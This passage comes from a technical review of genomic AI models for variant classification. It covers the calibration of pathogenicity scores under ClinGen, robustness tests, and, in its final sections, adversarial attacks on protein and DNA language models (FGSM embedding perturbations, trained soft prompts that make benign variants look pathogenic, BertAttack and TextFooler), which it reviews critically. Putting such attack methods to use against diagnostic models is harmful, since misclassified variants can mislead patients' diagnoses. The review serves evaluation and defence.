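PrediXcan, a much simpler method, did better than Enformer. It fits a separate linear model to each gene, using variants and gene activity measured in many people. Of the 1,570 genes where both methods could be compared, PrediXcan made significant predictions for 921 and Enformer for 162. None of PrediXcan's significant predictions had the wrong direction. However, it cannot score variants absent from its training data, which rules it out for many rare variants. Its results mainly show that there was a genetic signal for Enformer to detect.

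*Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models* (Huang, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for four models, using blood-derived cell lines from 421 people and 3,259 genes. Enformer's average correlation across genes was 0.55, but the correlations across people centred near zero for all four models. The models often disagreed about the direction for the same gene. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of noise in the models, since an inherently hard-to-predict gene should have caused the same error in all four. The models agreed better on how strongly a gene's predictions tracked the measurements, so they seem to detect variants that matter but not the direction of their effect.

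Whether a variant increases or decreases a gene's activity matters for diagnosis. If a disease results from too little of a protein, a variant that increases the activity of the gene encoding that protein is unlikely to be the cause.

One likely explanation is that these models learned from a single reference genome and never saw the same gene with different variants. AlphaGenome also learned from reference sequences. When Google DeepMind announced it in June 2025, the company said it had not designed or validated the model for predictions from personal genomes. AlphaGenome's results on single variants therefore do not show how well it would do on the 2023 tests.

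Several groups have since trained models on many people's genomes. Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard (2026), in *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes*, built Variformer by further training a model on personal genomes with matched measurements of gene activity. *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, also from 2026, recommends such training because models trained only on the reference genome still predict differences between people poorly. Models trained on personal genomes need two tests, one on new people using genes from the training data, and one on genes absent from that data. A model could pass the first test by learning the common variants of each gene, as PrediXcan does, but fail the second.

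In a September 2026 preprint, *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues found that the models' high reported accuracy comes largely from telling whether a gene is on or off. The models were less good at predicting disease-relevant changes in genes that are on. They also found inconsistencies between published code and reported performance, and they consider personal gene expression prediction "far from solved" in disease research.

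### Protein models under plausible damage

Duan and Zhang reported 2,128 experiments on 11 models and 7 datasets in *Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Most of the models work with protein sequences or structures, and two build three-dimensional shapes from cryo-EM images, which are electron microscope images of frozen molecules. None of the models takes DNA as input.

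| Task | Models | How the study measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's function or structure | GearNet, ESM-GearNet, ESM-1, ProNet | AUPR, F1 or accuracy |
| Designing a sequence for a given shape | ESM-3, ProteinMPNN, ESM-IF1 | Share of the original amino acids recovered |
| Predicting the effects of mutations | SaProt, S3F, ESM-3, ESM-IF1, ProteinMPNN | Rank correlation, AUC or recall |
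| Building a shape from images | CryoDRGN, CryoNeRF | Resolution of the finished shape |

The team made two kinds of change. The first imitated damage that occurs when researchers collect and store data, such as small errors in atom positions, missing amino acids, mislabelled entries and blurred images. The second altered choices inside the software. For example, GearNet represents a protein as a network that links nearby amino acids, and the team varied the distance that counts as nearby. The team defined failure as a large drop in the task's usual score when the changes became stronger.

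GearNet's accuracy in predicting enzyme function fell by 6% to 15% under the first kind of change. Under the second, its AUPR dropped from 0.7 to 0.1 when the altered network differed from the original by only 1%. When atom positions contained errors, both ProNet and ESM-3 failed beyond the third level of severity. When the team mislabelled amino acids, ESM-3 failed but ProNet, which relies more on shape, remained stable.

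GearNet's accuracy fell, while that of BLAST, an older standard tool that searches for similar sequences, hardly changed. This comparison is less informative than it looks because BLAST uses only the order of the amino acids, so errors in atom positions do not affect its input.

Some of the changes may also alter the correct label. Breaking a chemical bond that holds a protein together could change what the protein does. If a file names the wrong amino acid, a sequence model will score a different protein, and it would be better to detect that the file is inconsistent. The results are therefore good evidence that damaged files can ruin predictions, but they do not always show that the model's prediction should have stayed the same.

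CryoDRGN was the exception, and it even withstood image changes chosen by adversarial search. Duan and Zhang suggest that it benefits from combining many images of the same molecule, which averages out the noise. Their figures show that this has limits. The table gives the resolution in ångströms, where lower is better:

| Change to the images | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
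| Blur | 3.50 | 3.50 | 8.61 |
| Rotation | 3.50 | 3.73 | 4.57 |
| Shift to one side | 3.50 | 7.20 | 64.66 |

A specification should also state how severe a change the model has to withstand. For example, researchers can usually trace a protein's chain at a resolution of 3.5 ångströms, but they would see almost no internal structure at 64.66 ångströms.

The study also tested a chain of three programs that design antibodies. AlphaFold 3, the second program, gave consistently high confidence scores, yet the binding energies that the third program calculated varied widely. A diagnostic pipeline is also a chain of programs, so its developer should test the final result as well as each part.

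### Language models and case notes

Language models that rank diagnoses or genes receive notes from doctors who describe the same patient in different words, list symptoms in different orders and leave things out. Many published robustness tests of medical language models change the input in less realistic ways than these.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies found in a search up to September 2025. Only 11 used situations that could plausibly occur in clinical work, while 19 used implausible ones and 3 used a mix. More than half of the 33 were preprints. None had genetics as its named specialty, although 24 covered a mixture of medical fields.

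In 15 of the 19 studies with implausible tests, the tester tried to deceive the model, for example by asking it to explain why a wrong answer was right. Three used inputs that no clinic would produce, and one swapped a basic attribute such as the patient's sex. Chang and colleagues recommend combining deceptive tests with realistic ones.

Their rules for missing information are easy to apply. Writing "family history not documented" in a note is a realistic way to remove information, but using software to replace every important medical word with a placeholder is not. Wrong information can be realistic too, if it could come from a patient's faulty memory or a mistake in a handover between doctors.

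In genetics, the tester again has to decide which edits should change the answer. The table illustrates the rule using the case of the infant with glaucoma, whose disease comes from two damaged copies of CYP1B1. The example does not come from a published test.

| Change to the note | Should the ranking change? |
|---|---|
| "Cloudy corneas" becomes "corneal opacity" | No |
| The symptoms appear in a different order | No |
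| The candidate genes appear in a different order | No |
| The family history becomes "not documented" | Perhaps slightly, with lower confidence |
| The mother and grandmother had the same disease | Yes, CYP1B1 should move down |

The last change suggests a disease that one damaged copy of a gene can cause, which fits CYP1B1 less well. Swapping the patient's sex should make no difference for many diseases, but it may change the correct ranking when a variant is on the X chromosome, because these variants often affect boys more severely than girls.

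Many language models can give different answers to the same note, so the tester has to measure this variation first. In a hypothetical test, a model ranks genes for 200 patients. Running it again on the same notes changes the top gene for 16 patients (8%), and rewording the notes changes it for 40 (20%). The tester should attribute only about 12 percentage points to the new wording. The tester should also record how often the correct gene drops out of the part of the list that analysts review, because a change of order among wrong genes may not affect the patient.

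Some AI agents run the analysis software themselves. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) has ten tasks in which an agent must complete a bioinformatics pipeline, and it includes changes to both the input data and the software tools. For these agents, a missing file or a renamed column is as realistic a test as a reworded symptom, and the correct response may be to stop with an error.

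## Testing whether a score can be trusted as clinical evidence

Most of the tests so far check whether a model ranks variants in the right order and whether its output stays stable when the data change. A laboratory also has to decide how many points a given score adds to a variant's total. The AUC does not determine that number. If scores range from 0 to 1, squaring them all would turn 0.9 into 0.81 and leave the AUC unchanged.

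Different tools also use different scales. According to Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, a score of 0.9 counts as three points toward a pathogenic classification if it comes from REVEL, two from VARITY_R and one from AlphaMissense. On ESM1b's scale, where low scores suggest damage, 0.9 would count as moderate evidence that the variant is benign. Researchers use "calibration" to mean both the match between a score and the real probability that the variant is pathogenic, and the work of establishing that match.

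### From a likelihood ratio to points

The calculation starts from the prior, which is the share of pathogenic variants before anyone looks at the scores. Call it p. Suppose a range of scores contains a share a of all pathogenic variants and a share b of all benign ones. Among N variants, the range then holds a × p × N pathogenic variants and b × (1 − p) × N benign ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a variant in the range is pathogenic:

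odds = (a ÷ b) × (p ÷ (1 − p)) = likelihood ratio × prior odds

posterior probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022), in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*, estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic, which gives prior odds of 0.0441 ÷ 0.9559 = 0.0461. If a hypothetical score range held 34% of the pathogenic variants and 1% of the benign ones, its likelihood ratio would be 34. The posterior odds would then be 34 × 0.0461 = 1.57, so a variant in that range would have a 61% probability of being pathogenic. Among 10,000 such rare variants, the range would contain about 150 of the 441 pathogenic variants and 96 of the 9,559 benign ones.

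On the ACMG/AMP point scale, every point multiplies the odds by the same factor, so adding points is the same as multiplying likelihood ratios. With a prior of 4.41%, the factor is 2.406:

| Evidence | Points | Lowest likelihood ratio | Posterior probability from this evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.406 | 10% |
| Moderate | 2 | 5.790 | 21% |
| (no name) | 3 | 13.9 | 39% |
| Strong | 4 | 33.53 | 61% |
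| Very strong | 8 | 1,124 | 98% |

The likelihood ratio thresholds for benign evidence are the reciprocals of those for pathogenic evidence. BP4 at the supporting level, for example, requires a likelihood ratio of at most 1 ÷ 2.406, or 0.416.

Pejaver and colleagues obtained these constants by requiring a probability of at least 90% for combinations of evidence classified as likely pathogenic under the rules, and at least 99% for those classified as pathogenic. Six points multiply the odds by 2.406⁶, about 194, and bring the probability to about 90%. Five points bring it to 79%. On this scale, PP3 raises the probability for the infant's CYP1B1 variant from 79% to about 90%.

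At the strong end of the scale, a rise of one percentage point in the false-positive rate can halve the likelihood ratio. Suppose the laboratory starts receiving different patients, and the score range in the invented example now includes 2% of the benign variants instead of 1%. The likelihood ratio falls to 17, the posterior probability falls to 44%, and the evidence drops from four points to three. The 2015 rules have no three-point level, so under them the score would count only as moderate evidence, worth two points. The predictor still finds as many pathogenic variants as before and keeps 98% of the benign ones out of the range, and its AUC may hardly change.

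The constants depend on the prior. An older version of the framework, by Tavtigian and colleagues, assumed that 10% of variants are pathogenic and set very strong evidence at a likelihood ratio of 350, which puts strong evidence at 18.7. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* used those figures to calibrate a new model. A score range with a likelihood ratio of 20 would be strong evidence in that paper but worth only three points on the scale above. A laboratory therefore needs to check which prior a developer used before it adopts a published threshold.

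### How the ClinGen method sets thresholds

The 2015 rules asked laboratories to apply PP3 when several tools agreed, and many laboratories used the cut-offs the tools' developers had suggested. Pejaver and colleagues checked this practice for SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD, three older predictors that remain common in clinics. At the suggested cut-offs, none of them reached the supporting level of evidence, alone or in combination. Variants at CADD's cut-off of 20 had a likelihood ratio of 0.157, which is moderate evidence that they are benign. In gnomAD, 65.1% of rare missense variants scored at or beyond that cut-off, although only about 4.41% are likely to be pathogenic.

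To replace such cut-offs, Pejaver and colleagues collected 11,834 rare missense variants with a ClinVar classification, from 1,914 genes, and removed those in the tools' training data where they could obtain the lists. They also needed the prior probability that a variant is pathogenic. They could not take it from ClinVar, where the share of pathogenic variants is far higher than in the population. Instead, a program repeatedly picked a known pathogenic variant at random and removed the most similar variant from a gnomAD set. The matches became much more distant once the variants resembling pathogenic ones had run out. By then the program had removed 4.41% of the set, which was the estimate of the prior.

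The next step is to estimate a local likelihood ratio for every score. The software places a narrow window around the score and counts the pathogenic and benign variants inside it, weighting the benign ones so that the overall mix matches the prior. Each window must include at least 100 classified variants and 3% of the gnomAD variants, so it widens where data are sparse. The threshold for supporting evidence is the lowest score at which the ratio is at least 2.406 and remains so for all higher scores. To be cautious, the method applies this rule to the ratio's lower 95% confidence bound, estimated from 10,000 random resamples. It sets the thresholds for the other strengths the same way. Scores between the supporting PP3 and supporting BP4 thresholds are indeterminate and receive no points.

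An invented example shows why the window has to be narrow. Suppose a tool gives scores between 0.6 and 0.8 to 20% of pathogenic variants and 10% of benign ones, a ratio of 2, and scores above 0.8 to 60% and 2%, a ratio of 30. A laboratory that grouped all scores above 0.6 would calculate 80% ÷ 12% = 6.7 and give every variant in the group two points. Variants scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 would then get two points, although their ratio of 2 is too low for even one.

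### The thresholds for REVEL, AlphaMissense and ESM1b

Of the 13 tools in the first calibration, Pejaver and colleagues recommended four: BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4. These could provide strong evidence that a variant is pathogenic and at least moderate evidence that one is benign. Developers of all four tools co-wrote the paper, but its data and code are public. Bergquist and colleagues later used the same method and data to calibrate newer tools, and added score intervals worth three points of evidence in anticipation of the revised rules.

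| Points | REVEL | AlphaMissense | ESM1b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | up to 0.016 | not reached | not reached |
| −3 | 0.017 to 0.052 | up to 0.070 | 8.8 or more |
| −2 | 0.053 to 0.183 | 0.071 to 0.099 | −3.1 to 8.7 |
| −1 | 0.184 to 0.290 | 0.100 to 0.169 | −6.3 to −3.2 |
| 0 | 0.291 to 0.643 | 0.170 to 0.791 | −10.6 to −6.4 |
| +1 | 0.644 to 0.772 | 0.792 to 0.905 | −12.1 to −10.7 |
| +2 | 0.773 to 0.878 | 0.906 to 0.971 | −13.9 to −12.2 |
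| +3 | 0.879 to 0.931 | 0.972 to 0.989 | −23.9 to −14.0 |
| +4 | 0.932 or more | 0.990 or more | −24.0 or less |

The developers' own cut-offs, 0.564 for AlphaMissense and −7.5 for ESM1b, lie in the indeterminate zone. The score of −6.9 from the invented example in the first section does too.

Both papers checked the intervals on 9,114 variants that entered ClinVar after the calibration data closed. Nearly all the intervals had the likelihood ratio they were supposed to have, but some of the older tools fell short in the three-point interval. The newer tools' strongest intervals are hard to judge because few variants scored high enough to earn four points from AlphaMissense and none reached −24.0 on ESM1b. Bergquist and colleagues conclude that the newer tools offer at best a modest improvement over the four earlier ones.

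The preprint *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* counted rare missense variants in 300 research participants with rare diseases and found a median of one variant with strong PP3 evidence per person (range 0 to 4). Some geneticists had worried that the new thresholds would give laboratories too many variants with strong evidence, but an analyst can manage this number. The count does not show how many of those variants caused the participants' diseases.

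The thresholds are valid only if the laboratory follows two further rules. First, it must choose one tool before seeing any scores. If three tools each give strong evidence of pathogenicity to 1% of benign variants, and mostly to different ones, a laboratory that always picks the highest result will give strong evidence to nearly 3% of benign variants. Second, it must not count the same fact twice. A separate code, PM1, gives points to variants in a critical part of a protein, and predictors already take such positions into account, so Pejaver and colleagues cap the combined points from PP3 and PM1 at four.

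Weaknesses in the labels, including their circularity, carry over to the calibration. The calibration also pools all genes, so a threshold that is right on average can be wrong for the specific gene an analyst is assessing.

### When one threshold does not fit every gene

The May 2026 preprint *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues) gives an example from MSH2, a gene whose variants can cause hereditary bowel cancer. Several REVEL intervals that qualify for PP3 under the genome-wide thresholds contained no excess of pathogenic MSH2 variants. The genome-wide thresholds gave evidence in the correct direction to 53% of the gene's classified variants, compared with 93% for thresholds fitted to MSH2.

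Genes also differ in their priors. Chen and colleagues estimated priors for 648 genes with the matching method that produced the 4.41%. The estimates ranged from almost zero to 32.2%, with a median of 5%. No independent standard exists for checking them. The estimates agreed well with two other sources for LDLR and ATM, but the sources diverged for many genes with less data.

Fitting thresholds to one gene takes many classified variants. Chen and colleagues required at least 50, and if a gene had fewer than 100, between 40% and 70% of them had to be pathogenic. They accepted a less even mix for genes with 100 or more. They could calibrate at least one of three predictors (REVEL, AlphaMissense and MutPred2) for 132 genes, about 3% of those with an established link to disease. These genes are heavily tested, however, with a median of 565 uncertain missense variants each in ClinVar, compared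 with 28 for other genes.

A sliding window does not work well with 50 variants, so the team let software choose among 11 calibration methods for each gene. It created 30 artificial data sets that resembled the gene's real scores but had known probabilities, and measured how far each method missed. The unit of error was the evidence point:

points = log(likelihood ratio) ÷ log(likelihood ratio worth one point)

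With the genome-wide constants, a ratio of 34 gives 4.0 points and a ratio of 17 gives 3.2. Chen and colleagues counted a calibration as successful if the average error was at most one point. That limit is generous for a variant such as p.Ala237Glu, because a one-point difference would change its class.

For the remaining genes, they pooled protein domains, the parts of a protein that fold as separate units. They sorted 11,565 domains into about 100 clusters per predictor by the shape of their score distributions and calibrated each cluster as if it were one gene. In the protein made from COL12A1, for example, the collagen domains tend to score high on REVEL and the fibronectin domains low, so the two kinds went into different clusters with different thresholds. In the cluster with the collagen domains, the number of possible variants left without evidence fell from 7,707 to 1,445.

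Across genes and predictors, gene-specific thresholds raised the median share of variants that received any evidence from 68% to 80%. For REVEL, the gain in correctly directed evidence outweighed any rise in false positives in 96 of 101 genes. Much of the benefit was on the benign side. With the domain clusters, the share of pathogenic variants that received PP3 from REVEL fell by 11.4 percentage points, and the share with strong PP3 fell by 26.7 points. Some of that loss may correct evidence that was too strong, but the share of pathogenic variants that wrongly received BP4 also rose by 3.2 percentage points.

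Because of this circularity in ClinVar's labels, Chen and colleagues also used classifications from ClinGen's expert panels, which record all the evidence behind each one. They took 787 variants in 23 genes and replaced the panels' computational evidence with their own gene-specific REVEL evidence. The number of uncertain variants fell from 135 to 103, and no variant switched between pathogenic and benign. In a second test, they kept only variants that the panels could classify without computational evidence. The gene-specific thresholds agreed with these classifications at least as often as the genome-wide ones in 12 of 16 genes. The domain clusters did better than the genome-wide thresholds in only 7 of 14, so the case for them is weaker.

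Evidence from people is weaker still. In the All of Us data, carriers of BRCA2 variants with more points from AlphaMissense or MutPred2 were more likely to have the associated disease. REVEL showed no significant association with either set of thresholds, and results for most other genes were inconsistent.

### Miscalibration within a protein

In a 2025 preprint, Passi and colleagues looked for errors at single amino acid positions. They used the expected calibration error, which groups variants by predicted probability and compares that probability with the proportion of variants in the group that are pathogenic. If 100 variants receive a probability of about 0.80 and 70 of them are pathogenic, the error for that group is about 0.10. The final figure is the average error across groups, weighted by group size.

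Eight predictors calibrated on clinical variants from ProteinGym had an average error of only 0.042, but the error was up to five times as high when measured only in disordered regions or only at positions where two proteins touch. The predictions were too cautious in disordered regions and too confident at the contact sites. AlphaMissense's published scores remained relatively reliable at contact sites, probably because the model uses protein structure.

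RaCoon, the proposed remedy, converts ESM1b scores into probabilities separately for groups of positions. The groups depend on disorder, contact with other proteins, whether the normal amino acid contains sulphur, and the length of the protein. One variant in RAG2, an immune gene, has a score of −7.03, which RaCoon converts to a 73% probability of being pathogenic. A variant in ARID1A has a more suspicious score of −8.91 but gets only 29%, and ClinVar lists it as benign. On ProteinGym, the AUC rose from 0.912 to 0.924. Within single proteins, the average AUC rose less, from 0.903 to 0.909.

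RaCoon needs little data. Passi and colleagues settled on 400 classified variants for fitting the score distributions. But it takes the share of pathogenic variants in each group from existing labels, so researchers' choices about what to study can bias its probabilities. All its results come from benchmarks, and it produces probabilities rather than PP3 or BP4 points.

### Stress tests for a calibration

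These studies suggest that a laboratory should test its own thresholds by gene, as the cardiac panel did, and also by protein region and score interval. It can express any shortfall in points. Sample size is the main limit on this test. Suppose the laboratory has 200 pathogenic and 1,000 benign variants, and its top score interval contains 34% of the pathogenic variants and 1% of the benign ones. The measured likelihood ratio is 34, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 65, so the true value could be worth three points or four. Hardly any gene has 1,000 classified benign missense variants, so for most genes a laboratory can confirm supporting or moderate evidence at best. To test for strong evidence, it has to pool similar genes or domains.

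Disease prevalence requires a different test. In the screening of healthy people, a smaller share of variants is pathogenic than among patients with symptoms. As with the two invented ancestry groups earlier, this alone does not change the likelihood ratio, but it changes what a total means. The table applies the formula above to four priors, the last of which is the highest that Chen and colleagues found for any gene:

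| Prior | Probability after strong PP3 alone (ratio 34) | Probability after six points (ratio 194) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 66% |
| 4.41% | 61% | 90% |
| 10% | 79% | 96% |
| 32.2% | 94% | 99% |

In a screening programme with a prior of 1%, a variant with six points would count as likely pathogenic, but one in three such variants would be benign. The laboratory should calculate its results for the lowest prior it expects. It should also remeasure the likelihood ratio in the new group, because the mix of variants may have changed along with their number.

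Prevalence matters even more for models that report a probability directly. Chen and colleagues give the correction. The tester first removes the prior of the calibration data and then applies the right one:

likelihood ratio = (reported odds) ÷ (prior odds in the calibration data)

Suppose a model calibrated on equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants gives a variant a 0.9 probability of being pathogenic. The prior odds were 1 and the reported odds are 9, so the likelihood ratio is 9. With a prior of 4.41%, the real probability is 29%, and the score is worth two points. RaCoon's percentages need the same correction, since about half of the ProteinGym variants and 31% of its ClinVar set are pathogenic.

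A model update can undo a calibration without affecting accuracy. If a new version of REVEL raised every score by 0.03, the AUC would be identical, but a variant that moved from 0.91 to 0.94 would go from three points of evidence to four. *Calibration of in-frame indel variant effect predictors for clinical variant classification* therefore ties its thresholds to specified versions of the tools. Before using a new version, the laboratory should score a fixed set of variants with both versions, count how many change evidence code, and check the likelihood ratio of each interval again. It can then rerun the uncertain variants it has already reported to patients, as *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations* (Dubé, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did with the ClinGen thresholds. To do this, the laboratory must have stored the raw score and the exact version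 of the tool each time. Pejaver and colleagues want ClinVar to record the same details.

### When a model should return no evidence

A score in the indeterminate zone hardly changes the probability that a variant is pathogenic, which stays between about 2% and 10% if the prior was 4.41%. Such a score should count for zero points, and the analyst has to look for other evidence. For most of the 13 tools that Pejaver and colleagues tested, between 26% and 50% of rare missense variants in gnomAD had an indeterminate score or no score. *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* showed that the number of such variants per person also varies with ancestry.

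Sometimes a tool should have no recommended thresholds. EVE appeared to reach moderate evidence for both pathogenicity and benignity, but it had no score for about half of the benign variants in the calibration set, and the genes it didn't cover had an unusual ratio of pathogenic to benign variants. Bergquist and colleagues therefore declined to recommend thresholds for EVE, because it was unclear whether they would hold for the missing genes.

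A laboratory may also have to withhold points for individual genes, as in the cardiac panel, or for whole types of variant. Missense thresholds do not apply to in-frame indels, which add or remove whole amino acids. None of the indel predictors in the calibration study met the standard ClinGen set for missense tools, although three reached moderate evidence for pathogenicity and supporting evidence for benignity.

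When a tool abstains, the variant receives no evidence code and is more likely to remain uncertain. A tool could also avoid all errors by never returning any evidence. A test report should therefore give, for each gene or region, the share of variants that received a code and the likelihood ratio among them. If a developer narrows the indeterminate zone, the share will rise, and the likelihood ratio will show whether the evidence is strong enough to justify the points assigned to the extra codes.

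## Adversarial tests of genomic models

An adversarial test uses a search program that tries many small changes to an input and keeps those that push the model towards a wrong answer. In the tests described so far, a person chose what to change, such as the ancestry group, the sequencing machine or the gene. The search can be white-box, using the model's internal calculations to pick the changes, or black-box, using only the model's outputs.

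Researchers have run adversarial tests on protein models, DNA models and gene-expression classifiers. All the results below come from benchmark data, and none measures misdiagnosis in patients.

### Attacks on heart-disease variants

The experiments closest to clinical variant classification are in the preprint *SafeGenes* (Zhan and Moore, 2025). Zhan and Moore attacked protein language models from the ESM family, including ESM1b, after fine-tuning them on rare missense variants with known classes, linked to either cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) or arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm).

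The models score a variant by its pseudo-log-likelihood ratio. The software first adds up, over the whole protein, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each amino acid present:

PLL(protein) = sum over positions of log P(amino acid at that position)

It does this for the normal protein and for the changed one, and takes the size of the difference:

λ = |PLL(normal) − PLL(changed)|

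The ESM1b score in the first section compared two amino acids at one position. This one covers every position, since a changed amino acid can also make its neighbours less probable. An invented protein of three amino acids shows the calculation:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | PLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −1.43 |
| Changed | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −3.22 |

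Here λ is 1.79. A further formula turns it into a probability that the variant is pathogenic:

probability = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ)) − 1

The example comes out at 71%. A λ of 0 gives 0%, and a λ of about 1.1 gives 50%.

The first attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Before an ESM model processes a protein, it converts each amino acid into a list of numbers called an embedding. FGSM changes all of these numbers slightly:

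attacked embedding = embedding + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The loss measures how wrong the prediction is. Its gradient shows whether slightly increasing a given number in the embedding would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only that direction, changing every number by the same amount, ε, to raise the loss. Zhan and Moore set ε to 0.01.

Such tiny steps can matter because there are so many of them. ESM1b uses 1,280 numbers per amino acid, so a protein of 500 amino acids has 640,000. If the gradient for each number had a size of 0.0001 (an invented figure), steps of 0.01 would raise the loss by roughly 640,000 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.64, which would cut the probability the model gives to the correct class from 90% to 47%.

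The second attack places ten extra embeddings, called a soft prompt, in front of both the normal and the changed protein, without altering the protein's own embeddings. The extra embeddings start as random numbers, and training adjusts them to make the predictions worse. One version is trained to make benign variants look pathogenic and pathogenic variants look benign, while the targeted version is trained only to make benign variants look pathogenic. The same soft prompt is used for every variant, whereas FGSM calculates a new change for each one.

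The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) attack lowered the AUC for arrhythmia variants from 0.80 to 0.78 and weakened confident pathogenic predictions the most. The targeted prompt lowered the AUPR from 0.69 to 0.65 for cardiomyopathy and from 0.83 to 0.79 for arrhythmia. For most benign variants, λ changed only a little, but for some it rose by more than 1.0. A rise from 0.1 to 1.1 would increase a variant's probability of being pathogenic from 5% to 50%.

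Later in 2025, Zhan (2025), in *Biosecurity-Aware AI*, built the targeted attack into an auditing program called SAGE. It runs the attack, tracks the model's accuracy and has a language model write a report. The paper was on the programme of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It gives these results before and after the attack:

| Model | Cardiomyopathy AUC | Cardiomyopathy AUPR | Arrhythmia AUC | Arrhythmia AUPR |
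|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2, small | 0.63 → 0.56 | 0.69 → 0.64 | 0.78 → 0.68 | 0.85 → 0.79 |
| ESM2, large | 0.74 → 0.70 | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.85 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.80 |
| ESM1b | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.83 → 0.78 | 0.89 → 0.84 | 0.91 → 0.82 |
| ESM1v | 0.76 → 0.71 | 0.80 → 0.72 | 0.92 → 0.84 | 0.94 → 0.81 |

### Problems with these results

The attacked inputs do not correspond to any protein. There are 20 standard amino acids, so each position in a real protein can have only one of 20 embeddings, and FGSM produces values between them. The amino acids never change, although Zhan and Moore describe the method as a test with near-identical sequences. Replacing each attacked embedding with that of the nearest amino acid would probably give back the original protein. The soft prompt has no biological counterpart either, and no sequencing error or patient's variant could add ten such vectors to an input.

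Both papers are also inconsistent about what the attack trained. *SafeGenes* variously says that it trained the whole protein model together with the prompt, only the prompt, or the prompt and the final classification layer. Zhan gives the first two versions. If the model's weights stayed fixed, the drop in AUC measures how sensitive a finished model is. If the weights changed too, the experiment trained the model to classify benign variants as pathogenic, which would probably work on any model and reveals little about the original one. The developers have published code, so an outside group could check which parts were trained.

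*SafeGenes* reports two different results for FGSM on cardiomyopathy variants. The AUC with all the data falls from 0.78 to 0.73 in a comparison of training-set sizes, but from 0.80 to 0.62 in a separate plot for the same disease. The preprint does not explain this difference, which affects its main conclusion. Zhan and Moore call the targeted prompt the most damaging attack and describe the losses from FGSM as minor or moderate, but a drop of 0.18 would be larger than any AUC drop in the SAGE table, where the largest is 0.10.

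The SAGE paper concludes that larger models resist attacks better. Of the two ESM2 models, the small one lost more AUC on both diseases, which supports this, but it lost less AUPR (0.05 and 0.06, against 0.07 and 0.09 for the large one). The largest loss in the table, 0.13 in AUPR on arrhythmia, was for ESM1v, one of the larger models. Zhan acknowledges that size alone does not determine resistance. The table is weak evidence in any case, because it compares one small model with three larger ones of about the same size and gives no confidence intervals.

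The two papers should not count as independent evidence. Both report the same p-value, 9.23 × 10⁻⁴, for the shift in benign cardiomyopathy scores, so the second paper probably reuses the first one's experiment. The second paper's case study also fits poorly with the paper's own table. It names the large ESM2 model, but the AUC it reports partway through is 0.561, which is close to the small model's 0.56 and far from the large model's 0.70. The case study also gives "bioengineered strain" as an example of an inserted prompt, although ESM2 takes amino acid sequences as input, not English words.

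*SafeGenes* also lacks a control with random noise. Its June 2025 version and the SAGE table compare attacked inputs only with clean ones. A control could move each number in the embedding up or down by 0.01 at random, or put ten random vectors in front of the protein. In the invented example above, random changes would largely cancel out, typically changing the loss by about 0.0008 instead of 0.64. If random noise lowered the AUC as much as FGSM did, the model would be unstable, and ordinary errors could cause the same failures. If random noise had no effect, the failures would depend on someone deliberately searching for changes that cause them.

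Random amino acid changes can raise a protein model's perplexity, which increases when the model assigns a sequence a lower probability. *Probing Adversarial Robustness of Protein Language Models* replaced random amino acids in eight proteins. In the smallest ESM2 model, perplexity rose by 9.9% on average when 1% of the amino acids changed and by 23.5% when 10% did. Part of this rise may be appropriate, because the edits produce different proteins. The study did not test disease classification, so it cannot replace the missing control.

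Zhan and Moore attacked versions of ESM1b that they had retrained for heart disease, but ClinGen's recommended thresholds apply to the original model. A diagnostic laboratory therefore cannot use the drop from 0.81 to 0.74 to calculate how many variants would gain or lose PP3.

### Attacks that change DNA letters

*GenoArmory* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), also a preprint, reports a much larger comparison on DNA, with 26 datasets and five models (DNABERT-2, two versions of Nucleotide Transformer, HyenaDNA and GenomeOcean). The models had to recognise features in stretches of 70 to 1,000 letters, such as promoters (regions where the cell starts reading a gene), places where certain proteins bind, and chemical marks on DNA packaging. None of the tasks involved predicting whether a variant causes disease.

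| Attack | How it chooses changes | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | A language model proposes replacements that suit the surrounding sequence | 99.0% |
| TextFooler | The program ranks parts of the input by their influence on the prediction and replaces the most influential | 94.7% |
| PGD | The program repeats small gradient steps like those of FGSM, within a limit | 39.1% |
| FIMBA | The program moves the most influential features towards the values of a different example | 37.1% |

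Success here means the relative loss of accuracy:

attack success = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

On this measure, the lower figures look milder than they are. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on a task with two equally common classes. An attack that reduced it to guessing would lower its accuracy to 50%, giving an attack success of (80 − 50) ÷ 80 = 37.5%. PGD and FIMBA may therefore have left the models doing little better than guessing on some tasks. An attack success of 99% means the model is nearly always wrong, which requires a search for inputs that lead it away from the correct label.

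An attack's average success rate can also hide large differences between datasets, so a laboratory cannot use it to predict how a model will behave on a particular one. PGD's average success rate against HyenaDNA was 47.9%, but of the five datasets about protein binding in mice, its rate was below 5% on three and above 90% on two.

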